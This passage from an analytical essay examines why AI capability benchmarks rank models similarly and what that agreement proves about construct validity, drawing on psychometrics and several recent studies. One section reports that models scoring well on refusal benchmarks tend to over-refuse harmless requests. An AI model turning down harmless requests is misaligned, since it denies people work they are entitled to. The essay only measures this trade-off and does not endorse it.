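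Including the close pairs lowered the method's accuracy only from 92.1% to 83.8% because they are a minority. About 454,000 of the roughly 590,000 comparisons were between models at least five points apart. If we treat the percentages as simple averages, the method was right on only about 56% of the closer pairs, which isn't much better than chance. This estimate is rough because the percentages are medians across benchmarks.

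Lin and Lin (2026) set a harder task in *Balance of Benchmarks*. They gathered 148 benchmarks from developers' own reports and held back whole families of related ones, so that a benchmark's ranking couldn't be predicted from a near-copy. A single overall ranking from the remaining benchmarks correlated with the hidden rankings at about 0.80, and at 0.84 in a smaller set of models with more complete results. They also showed that an overall ranking depends on the mix of benchmarks in it. When they listed the same benchmark several times with equal weights, models moved by about two places on average, which is a small shift among 354 model configurations except at the top of the ranking.

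The order of models is more robust than the distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fast AI is getting cheaper, placed 782 models on a capability scale using 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks served as anchors that linked older and newer models. The anchors' rankings agreed well, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.809 between pairs.

Six of the anchors behaved differently for models of different ages, a possible sign that test questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale, the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new. But the distances on the scale did change, and so did the estimate of how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Using the best single estimate of each model's capability, the yearly fall went from 59% to 32%. Zhu's main method, which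 allows for uncertainty in those estimates, gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, which could be due to chance. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments".

### Panels that span years

All these correlations depend on which models the panel includes. Suppose two benchmarks each rank nine models, three from each of three generations, and every newer model beats every older one on both. Within each generation, the two benchmarks put the three models in exactly opposite orders:

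| | Oldest generation | Middle generation | Newest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places on benchmark 1 | 9, 8, 7 | 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Places on benchmark 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

Across all nine models, Spearman's rho is 0.8, higher than Epoch's median. Among the three newest models it is −1. With five such generations of three models, rho across all of them would be 0.93, even though the benchmarks would still disagree about every pair of models from the same generation. A high correlation over a long period may therefore mean only that both benchmarks rank 2026 models above 2023 ones.

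Epoch AI says the wide range of models compared is a likely reason for some of the high correlations it found. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Zhu's ten anchor benchmarks have the same weakness by design. Each needed at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, so they all span the period when reasoning models arrived, and we should expect a high median correlation.

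Krakauer's figures for separate periods seem to show that agreement falls when the panel is narrower. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Krakauer calls the small-sample results provisional, which understates their weakness. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were random. Agreement may have fallen in the later period, but four models are too few to show it.

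*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) studies *benchmark agreement testing*, the practice of validating a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as established ones do. The researchers took results up to January 2024 from more than 40 benchmarks and measured how closely the benchmarks agreed, using Kendall's tau, for different selections of models. Benchmarks agreed less on sets of models that were neighbours in the ranking than on random sets of the same size, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller.

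The number of models also mattered. With only a handful, the standard deviation of tau across selections approached 0.25. Agreement between one pair of benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, so a designer could report either a moderate or a nearly perfect match. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models and reporting separate figures for broad and narrow groups. They also recommend comparing a new benchmark with a combination of established ones, because the result can depend on which single benchmark is used for comparison. Together, these recommendations cut the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.10. Epoch's minimum is five shared models, half the recommended number, which is a reason to trust its median more than its figure for any particular pair.

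### Where agreement is weakest

Benchmarks agree least about the top of the ranking, the part most people want to use. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models. In the data Ho and colleagues used, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the best available model was improving by about 0.55 units a year. The gap between the first and tenth models was therefore equal to four or five months of progress.

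Benchmarks disagree on how to rank close rivals partly because of noise. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that leaderboard scores contain substantial noise from unquantified sources. Noise limits how well two benchmarks can agree even if they measure exactly the same thing. In classical test theory, their maximum expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.8 can't be expected to correlate above 0.8. Reliability also falls when the models are similar, because the same amount of noise then makes up more of the difference between their scores.

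Differences in skill account for another part. Epoch's second component separates agentic work from vision and maths. The second component in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data has coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition maths at the other. That component puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet above the much newer GPT-5.5, so it clearly doesn't rank models by strength. Krakauer reports almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, which tests short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, but accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

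Differences in subject matter can't explain why benchmarks for the same skill disagree. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.52. This means that two benchmarks agree on the order of 76% of model pairs on average, almost the same as in Epoch's data, where the figure of 0.73 is a rho rather than a tau. The two maths benchmarks agreed less with each other (0.55) than with benchmarks of common-sense reasoning (0.64).

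Zhang and colleagues suspected that models were unequally prepared for a given test, since some developers' training data contain far more material resembling it. To remove this advantage, they trained every model on the same practice questions for a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark's separate test questions. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two maths benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions that had been the outlier, rose from an average agreement of 0.23 with the other benchmarks to 0.74. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

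Much of the ordinary disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in preparation. But rankings made after equal training reflect what models could do once adapted to a task, which Zhang and colleagues call their potential. A customer who uses a model as it comes relies on whatever preparation its developer gave it, so the lower figure of 0.52 is more relevant to that customer. The experiment would also be hard to repeat on the leading commercial models, because some developers don't readily let outsiders train them. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the largest was 200 times the size of the smallest. Such a wide range raises agreement in the same way as a panel that spans years. Equal training might also make benchmarks agree on how to rank close rivals, but testing that would require models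 of similar strength.

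## Why different definitions produce nearly the same order

Many disputes about the meaning of "capable" are really about how much each ability should count. A software company gives coding a large weight, a physicist may give more to maths, and each can rank models by a weighted average. Take three models with these scores:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 |
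| B | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 75 | 40 |

If model A beats model B on every ability, A has the higher weighted average whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Choosing different non-negative weights can't reverse the order of such a pair.

Neither B nor C dominates the other. If the weights on coding, maths and writing are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, and add up to 1, B's lead over C is

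10*w*₁ − 20*w*₂ + 10*w*₃ = 10 − 30*w*₂

B therefore ranks above C when maths has less than a third of the weight, and below it when maths has more. With equal weights, both average 55. C can overtake A only if maths gets more than 80% of the weight.

Suppose two people have no shared view of what matters, so each chooses weights independently and at random, with every possible split equally likely. They will always agree on the order of A and B, and will agree 94% of the time on A and C and 51% of the time on B and C. Averaged over the three pairs, they will agree 82% of the time.

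The economist Amartya Sen dealt with the same problem in judging welfare and inequality. Sen accepted a comparison only when every weighting under consideration gave the same result, and left all other pairs unranked. This *intersection ordering* is partial, with A ranked above B but no order between B and C. More pairs can be ranked as people narrow the range of weights. If everyone accepts that maths deserves between 10% and 30% of the weight, B ranks above C without dominating it. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, extend Sen's approach to questions such as pandemic policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They argue that a complete ranking is often too much to ask for.

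Dominance helped settle a dispute in Denver in the 1970s. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts that the city's police wanted a new bullet with more stopping power, and that civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on all three, then weighted the ratings equally. The top-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously, so all parties accepted it. Because only eight bullets were undominated, any sensible weighting would have picked one of them.

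Dominance also depends only on which model is ahead on each ability. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same, but can move the switching point between B and C. If a new way of scoring maths halved C's lead there, the switch would come at a weight of one half. Dominance holds for weighted averages and for any other rule, such as the geometric mean, under which doing better on one ability never lowers the overall result.

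If model A leads model B on every test, adding one test on which B leads is enough to end A's dominance, and a long list of tests gives many chances for that. Suppose there are ten tests with normally distributed scores. If the tests are uncorrelated, one model leads on all ten in only 1 of 512 pairs of models. If every two tests correlate at 0.7, this happens in about 35% of pairs. Most pairs therefore still need another explanation for why different definitions rank them in the same order.

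### Why changing the weights changes so little

The explanation goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks's *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). As Wainer explains in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), Wilks proved that if there are enough correlated tests, almost any weighted combination of them gives the same prediction. The main conditions are that a higher score is better on every test and that the tests correlate positively with one another.

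The effect appears with only two tests. One person might count coding once and maths twice, while another does the reverse. If the test scores are standardised and correlate at *r*, the two people's totals correlate at (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*). That is 0.80 when *r* is zero, the case Dawes gives, and 0.96 when *r* is 0.7.

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, went further and chose weights at random, requiring only that each had the right sign. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of several prediction problems. In one, they predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten pieces of information. The random formulas' predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.51 on average, and equal weights did better, at 0.60. Other graduate students who made the predictions by judgement averaged 0.33. Choosing relevant information and knowing whether each piece should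 raise or lower the prediction mattered more than getting the weights right.

People who disagree about capability may use different tests altogether, and not just different weights. Take ten standardised tests, every two of which correlate at *r*. One person averages five of them and another averages the other five. The variance of each average is *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), because averaging five tests keeps what they share and cuts the rest to a fifth. The covariance between the two averages is *r*. Their correlation is therefore

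*r* / (*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*))

Suppose two people each define AI capability as the average of five standardized test scores, with no test in common, and every pair of tests has correlation *r* across models. The two averages correlate at 0.92 when *r* is 0.7 and at 0.56 when *r* is 0.2. With normally distributed scores, the two people would agree on the order of 87% of pairs of models at *r* = 0.7 and 69% at *r* = 0.2. Two definitions that share no tests can therefore produce nearly the same ranking. Using more tests raises the correlation further, and with fifty on each side the averages correlate at 0.93 even when *r* is only 0.2.

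Two rankings with a correlation of 0.92 still disagree on 13% of pairs, mostly close rivals like those at the top of the ranking. Weights can therefore still matter to someone picking from the top, although *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) argues that they don't, because the order stays almost constant.

Another difficulty is that when tests fall into separate groups, their average correlation is a poor guide to how well two specialised definitions will agree. The psychometrician William Rozeboom thought the enthusiasm for equal weights was partly justified, but noted that its supporters had demonstrated their results on idealised sets of tests. Suppose five coding tests correlate with one another at 0.7, five maths tests do the same, and coding correlates with maths at only 0.2. The average correlation over all ten tests is 0.42. If every pair correlated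 at 0.42, the average score on any five tests would correlate at 0.79 with the average on the other five. But if one person uses only the coding tests and another only the maths tests, their averages correlate at just 0.26.

Some definitions break Wainer's conditions. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so practice counts against a model. For a buyer who cares about value for money, a higher price also counts against it. Wilks's theorem gives no reason to expect rankings based on these definitions to match a ranking by test scores.

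For definitions that meet the conditions, a ranking can be sound even if nobody can say exactly what it ranks. Dawes makes this point about university admissions. A psychology department would like to admit the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, but it has no precise definition of that and would have to wait at least twenty years to measure it. It can still be fairly confident that intelligence and past achievement help, so it can add up scores for the two. AI evaluators similarly disagree about what capability is, but none thinks that getting worse at coding makes a model more capable.

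### What makes the tests correlate

All this arithmetic takes the positive correlations between tests for granted. Whether the agreement will last depends on where the correlations come from.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark results would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and work on one does not improve the others. But customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities and the scores still rise together.

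The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of text from the web, yet they overtook programs that researchers had built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI's evidence about the present comes from "Claudiness", the second component in its data. Claude models took the top five places on it, and OpenAI models took the bottom five. In a purely deep world, removing the general component should leave only noise, which wouldn't sort models by developer. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI treats this pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, which seems right because the component barely stood out from chance.

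Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries. This seems to be stronger evidence for the contingent world, though the skills learned from such data could still carry over to other tasks. A cleaner test would be a benchmark of some unusual ability that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed the general ranking, that would favour the deep world. But, as Epoch AI admits, outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which abilities are unusual for a model.

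Model size could also produce the correlations. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores will be correlated in any panel that mixes small and large models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's number of parameters would predict, so size accounts for some of the correlation, but three quarters of it remains.

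Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor was an illusion and mostly stood in for model size. Ordinary factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain the correlations between scores, found one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns compared this with a *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences several underlying abilities and those abilities produce the scores, with some error specific to each task. In the structured model, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%.

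That doesn't follow, because the structured model differs from the ordinary one not only in including size but also in replacing the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the curve broke up the general factor, and size had little to do with it. The structured model was somewhat better than a rival method at predicting results on tasks Kearns had held back, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

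General progress over time also explains part of the agreement. Krakauer subtracted the steady rise in scores with release date from the results of 19 models on five benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and every pair still correlated positively. Newer models beat older ones on most things, but models that score well for their age on one benchmark also tend to score well for their age on the others.

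Some of the correlation may come from how people choose benchmarks. People soon stop using a benchmark if every model gets full marks or zero, because it can't rank them. Designers would probably think a benchmark was broken if it ranked old models above new ones. They also validate new benchmarks by checking that they agree with established ones, a practice that Perlitz and colleagues studied, so a new benchmark has to agree with the old ones to be accepted. Krakauer adds that developers train their models to do well on known benchmarks, a feedback loop that doesn't exist in tests of people. These practices would raise the correlations in either of Epoch AI's worlds.

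### The same dispute about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued over a similar pattern for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, was the cause. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as the first component of a set of test scores, which is a statistical fact, from *g* as a single mental capacity that produces those scores, which is a theory that critics can reject while still accepting the fact.

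Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the correlations could arise without any general capacity. Suppose the mind contains many small, independent processes, which psychologists later called bonds, and each test draws on a random 70% of them. Any two tests then share 70% of their bonds on average, and people's scores on them correlate at about 0.7. Language models have an obvious counterpart to bonds, because developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more from this text will do better on every test that draws on it.

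The mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, assumes that separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and then learns more words and facts by reading. The abilities become correlated even though no general ability underlay them at the start. Something similar could happen in AI if a model that has learned to program uses programs to check its maths.

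Different sets of mental tests give nearly the same *g*, and Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95. We should expect something like this under all three theories because of how averages work, even though it seems to favour a single capacity. If single tests correlate at only 0.5, the averages of two separate sets of twenty tests will correlate at 0.95, whatever made the single tests correlate.

### Counting the abilities

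Researchers who tried to count the abilities behind AI benchmark scores got conflicting answers. As Kearns recounts, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) expected to find several of the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but their data on 591 models supported only a general factor that explained about two thirds of the variance and a smaller one that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Epoch AI found one large component and a doubtful second one.

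The ADeLe Team, which developed the ADeLe evaluation method, blames the conflict on changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests. Factor analysis works from the differences between models. An ability that all the models in a panel have, or all lack, causes no differences and can't appear as a factor. Fluent English, for example, would hardly show up among today's leading models, because they all have it.

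The number of factors is the number of ways in which a particular set of models differ, which may be much smaller than the number of abilities they have. If all the models are strong in the same areas and weak in the same areas, a single factor can be enough to rank them, however uneven their abilities are. This answers the ADeLe Team's objection that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three capabilities while also calling their abilities jagged, meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. Adding people to the set would expose the jaggedness, because most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

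ADeLe, published in *Nature* in 2026, names 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Each question is rated, using rubrics written with experts, for how much of each ability it demands, and a model's profile shows how its success rate falls as each demand rises. The team used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models, the strongest of them OpenAI's o1, would answer correctly on types of task new to the prediction system. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method rated the right one as more likely to succeed between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring several abilities can therefore help predict single answers even when one dimension is enough to rank the models.

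### What specialised training would do to the rankings

The proposed causes of the correlations imply different outcomes if developers specialise more, for instance in one industry or one kind of task.

| Cause of the correlations | Effect of more specialised training |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Gains spread to other tasks, so benchmarks go on agreeing |
| Separate abilities that all developers work on | Agreement falls as developers' priorities diverge |
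| Model size | Agreement lasts between small and large models but falls among models of similar size |
| Shared training material | Agreement falls most between tasks that draw on different material |
| Abilities that help one another | Agreement lasts between closely linked abilities and weakens between distant ones |
| Selection of benchmarks | Agreement lasts among benchmarks chosen for agreeing, but not among others |

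Krakauer thinks specialisation has already had an effect. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers moving from a shared recipe to different designs and specialised training. But seven models per period is very few, and no second factor passed a statistical test in either period. The benchmarks were also getting too easy, with average scores rising from 59% to 80%, so noise may have lowered the agreement.

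Krakauer also reports signs that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the negative correlation reported is not evidence of this, because the method of analysis produces it anyway. After removing the first component from the scores of all 19 models, Krakauer found that the remaining scores on different benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.24. The first component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. With five benchmarks, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

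The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more informative. They found that benchmarks agreed more when models had equal practice. This is hard to reconcile with the view that one general ability underlies all the scores, because practice for one benchmark would then help just as much on the others. But after equal practice, the first component's share was also higher than one would expect if abilities were entirely separate, though the wide range of model sizes explains part of that. Size and general training probably separate weak models from strong ones on almost any test, while each developer's priorities strongly influence the order among models of similar strength.

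If specialisation lowered the typical correlation between tests from 0.7 to 0.2, the choice of definition would matter much more. Two people using separate sets of five tests would agree on 69% of pairs of models instead of 87%. One model would beat the other on all ten tests in about 4% of pairs, down from 35%. How far models specialise could depend on developers' budgets. Epoch AI expects that in a contingent world, models will keep improving at everything only while developers can afford each improvement separately. A developer with less to spend would have to choose which abilities to work on, and if rivals chose differently, the ranking of their models would depend more on what people meant by "capable".

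## Construct validity: what agreement between tests proves

Ranking primary school pupils by shoe size would give roughly the same order as ranking them by reading score, even though shoe size doesn't measure reading, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, agreement between AI benchmarks shows that the tests have something in common, but not that they measure the reasoning or knowledge in their names. Psychologists have three main accounts of what else a test needs to be valid.

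### Three accounts of a valid test

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the three accounts and asks which one suits AI. The oldest comes from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations with other constructs and things people can observe. For example, good reasoners should do well at logic puzzles and tend to have good working memories, but they needn't have much emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores show these relations. Shoe size fails this standard as a test of reading because, among children of the same age, it doesn't predict who can follow a difficult story.

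Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and Messick thought the ethical consequences of using the scores mattered too. A visitor could reasonably use shoe size to guess which of two pupils reads better, but a teacher couldn't use it to decide which seven-year-olds need extra reading lessons.

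Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2004, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Shoe size can't measure reading skill, however high the correlation, because reading skill doesn't affect shoe size.

The three accounts lead to different views of AI evaluators who agree on a ranking but not on a definition. For Cronbach and Meehl, people who expect different relations have different constructs in mind, even if they use the same word. Chollet expects a capable system to need little practice, while an employer who wants useful work may not care how much practice a model has had. When the two rank a pair of models the same way, they are measuring different things that happen to occur together. But if two evaluators expected all the same relations, their dispute over the definition would only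 be about words.

On Messick and Kane's account, evaluators can use a ranking before they settle the definition. If one model ranks highest under every proposed definition, a buyer has good reason to try it first. A claim that the model is good enough for a particular job needs separate evidence.

On Borsboom's account, the definitions are rival claims about what causes the scores, and agreement on rankings can't show which is right. But a measurement can succeed even when its users are wrong about what they are measuring. In the eighteenth century, some people thought heat was a fluid and others thought it was a kind of motion, but a thermometer worked equally well for both because temperature moved the mercury. If a single attribute causes AI benchmark scores, evaluators may all be measuring it while describing it wrongly. If the scores have many separate causes, as in Thomson's theory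 of mental bonds, there is no single attribute for the ranking to measure.

### The case for networks, and its weak points

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for AI, mainly because the other two are too demanding or offer too little. To meet Borsboom's causal standard, researchers would have to show that reasoning exists inside a model and produces its answers. So far, researchers studying the inner workings of AI models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. A supporter of the causal account could reply that we should therefore stop attributing capabilities to AI, but Freiesleben thinks this goes too far because such language helps people describe and predict what models do. The supporter could instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model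 to do well on another, so the causal account would have no causes left and would amount to a network like Cronbach and Meehl's.

Messick and Kane's account avoids these difficulties but gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. Freiesleben points out that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs usually need a network. Such a network is also easier to build for AI, because evaluators can easily run more tests on the same model, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many different abilities.

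Freiesleben proposes that evaluators choose the network before they write any questions, starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. They would then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that separately designed benchmarks for the same task agree. A weighted average of the task scores would give a reasoning score. Finally, they would check whether this score correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, as the network predicts.

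Borsboom doubted that relations to other terms are enough to identify more than a few psychological terms. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks may have been too sparse. Another objection is that a theory of human abilities may not fit AI. Freiesleben accepts this risk but thinks a human theory is the best starting point, because people will take "reasoning" to mean what it means in humans.

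A harder problem arises when the data contradict the network. Some studies suggest that language models combine very high reasoning scores with very low scores for working memory. Either the benchmarks are bad or the network is wrong, and the scores alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. That is sensible for a new benchmark, but as a general rule it could lead researchers to keep a mistaken network despite almost any evidence. Suppose emotional intelligence scores rise with reasoning scores across AI models, as most AI scores do. Researchers following the rule would blame the emotional intelligence test, although the two abilities may really develop together in AI.

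Borsboom also objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that real causes would produce correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary. This concedes most of the objection, because a single general ability and Thomson's many bonds could fit the same network equally well.

### Comparing tests of the same thing with tests of different things

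In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a procedure that exposes cases like the shoe sizes. Their *multitrait-multimethod matrix* requires researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods, and then compare the correlations. Suppose evaluators test reasoning and knowledge, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that a judge marks. Here are three possible results:

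| Pair of tests | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the first result, which is the one a test designer hopes for, tests of the same trait agree (*convergence*), and they agree more than tests of different traits do (*discrimination*). In the second, scores depend more on the format of the test than on the trait. In the third, the two reasoning tests agree as well as in the first, but they agree just as well with the knowledge tests. Someone who looked only at the top row would wrongly take the 0.7 as evidence that both tests measure reasoning in particular.

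Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied a looser version of this procedure to 56 existing benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They ran 53 models on them, including open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Existing benchmarks don't combine every concept with every method, so the researchers sorted them under eleven concepts. Four were capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and seven concerned safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests.

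They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of these, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an older collection of benchmark results, apparently because models lost marks for the form of their answers. The instructions for one of these four required single-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Three models are very few for comparing rankings, but faults like this one justify the exclusions.

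Among the remaining 48, the capability benchmarks gave results much like the third one in the table. Rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability, except for summarisation.

Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them, first from a single ability per model and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured how often a correct answer received a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this figure by an average of 1.6 percentage points for two reasoning benchmarks and by 1.1 points for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Reasoning benchmarks therefore differed from one another at least as much as they differed from knowledge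 benchmarks.

We should expect two reasoning benchmarks to rank models the same way if both measure general capability, so their agreement isn't evidence that they measure reasoning as opposed to knowledge. The same correlations can be evidence for a broad description of what a test measures and against a narrow one.

### Safety labels, formats and a misnamed benchmark

Safety benchmarks often failed even to converge. Correlations between benchmarks for bias, for refusal and for detecting unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative. Using separate abilities improved predictions by 3.2 points for two benchmarks of the same safety concept and by 1.2 points for two benchmarks of the same capability.

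The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal, which is turning down harmless requests. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 6.2 points. But one underlying trait, caution, might explain both sets of scores. A method that assumes a single ability would predict poorly even then, because it can't fit two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions.

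Score format also mattered. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. A shared format had a coefficient of 0.275, and a shared concept only 0.138. When they reduced format to whether or not an AI judge scored the benchmark, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

The second comparison is less informative than it looks, because AI judges marked all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones. A regression can therefore hardly separate the effect of concept from the effect of format. The exception, a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. This suggests that format has an effect, though it is only one benchmark.

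The bias benchmarks provide better evidence that design matters. Some of them test for both racial and gender bias. If these were distinct traits that the benchmarks measured well, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree more than one benchmark's gender and race scores do. Desai and colleagues found that the gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more.

BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The average correlation between rankings by BBQ accuracy and rankings on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the average correlation with rankings on other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).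 BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so an apparent fall in bias may be an improvement in reasoning.

Scores on a second bias benchmark, which asks models to guess people's incomes, tracked knowledge in the same way. The researchers tested this benchmark because they had noticed the pattern in their data, so the result needs confirming on new models. The BBQ result is more convincing because they had suspected BBQ from earlier research.

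### The general dimension and the limits of the comparison

Desai and colleagues point out that their labels are broad because many benchmark designers define their concepts vaguely. Low correlations also don't prove that a test is bad, because a safety concept may have several unrelated parts. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs that needn't correlate. The findings still held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

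A more serious limit is that they didn't remove the general capability dimension, which could hide real differences between abilities. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 with every test. That alone makes any two tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose that two reasoning tests correlate at 0.74, while reasoning and knowledge tests correlate at 0.64. The difference looks minor. But once general capability is removed, the correlation between the two reasoning tests is

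(0.74 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.28

and the one between reasoning and knowledge is zero. A separate reasoning ability would then exist, even though it barely affected the original correlations. The wide range of model sizes makes such an ability harder still to see. Desai and colleagues' results therefore show that these benchmarks don't separate reasoning from knowledge when they rank very different models. They don't show that models lack distinct abilities.

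*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a separate study from the one on AI prices, asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything distinct. Zhu removed part of the general dimension by subtracting the trend in scores over release dates. The main data were scores for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The configurations came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, where one model can appear under several reasoning settings.

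Zhu tested validity in two ways. The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own after the date adjustment. They didn't, because only one factor in the data was stronger than random scores would produce. For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. With decision-tree methods, the average predicted better than the three factors, but those methods were less accurate overall.

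The results of the two tests are compatible, though Zhu describes them as a disagreement and recommends that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test it passed. The structural test checked whether economic benchmarks stand apart from the rest, and the predictive test checked whether an average loses any information. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The gain is evidence that the leaderboard measures more than one dimension, but not that one of them is a separate ability to do economically useful work.

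### What general capability doesn't predict

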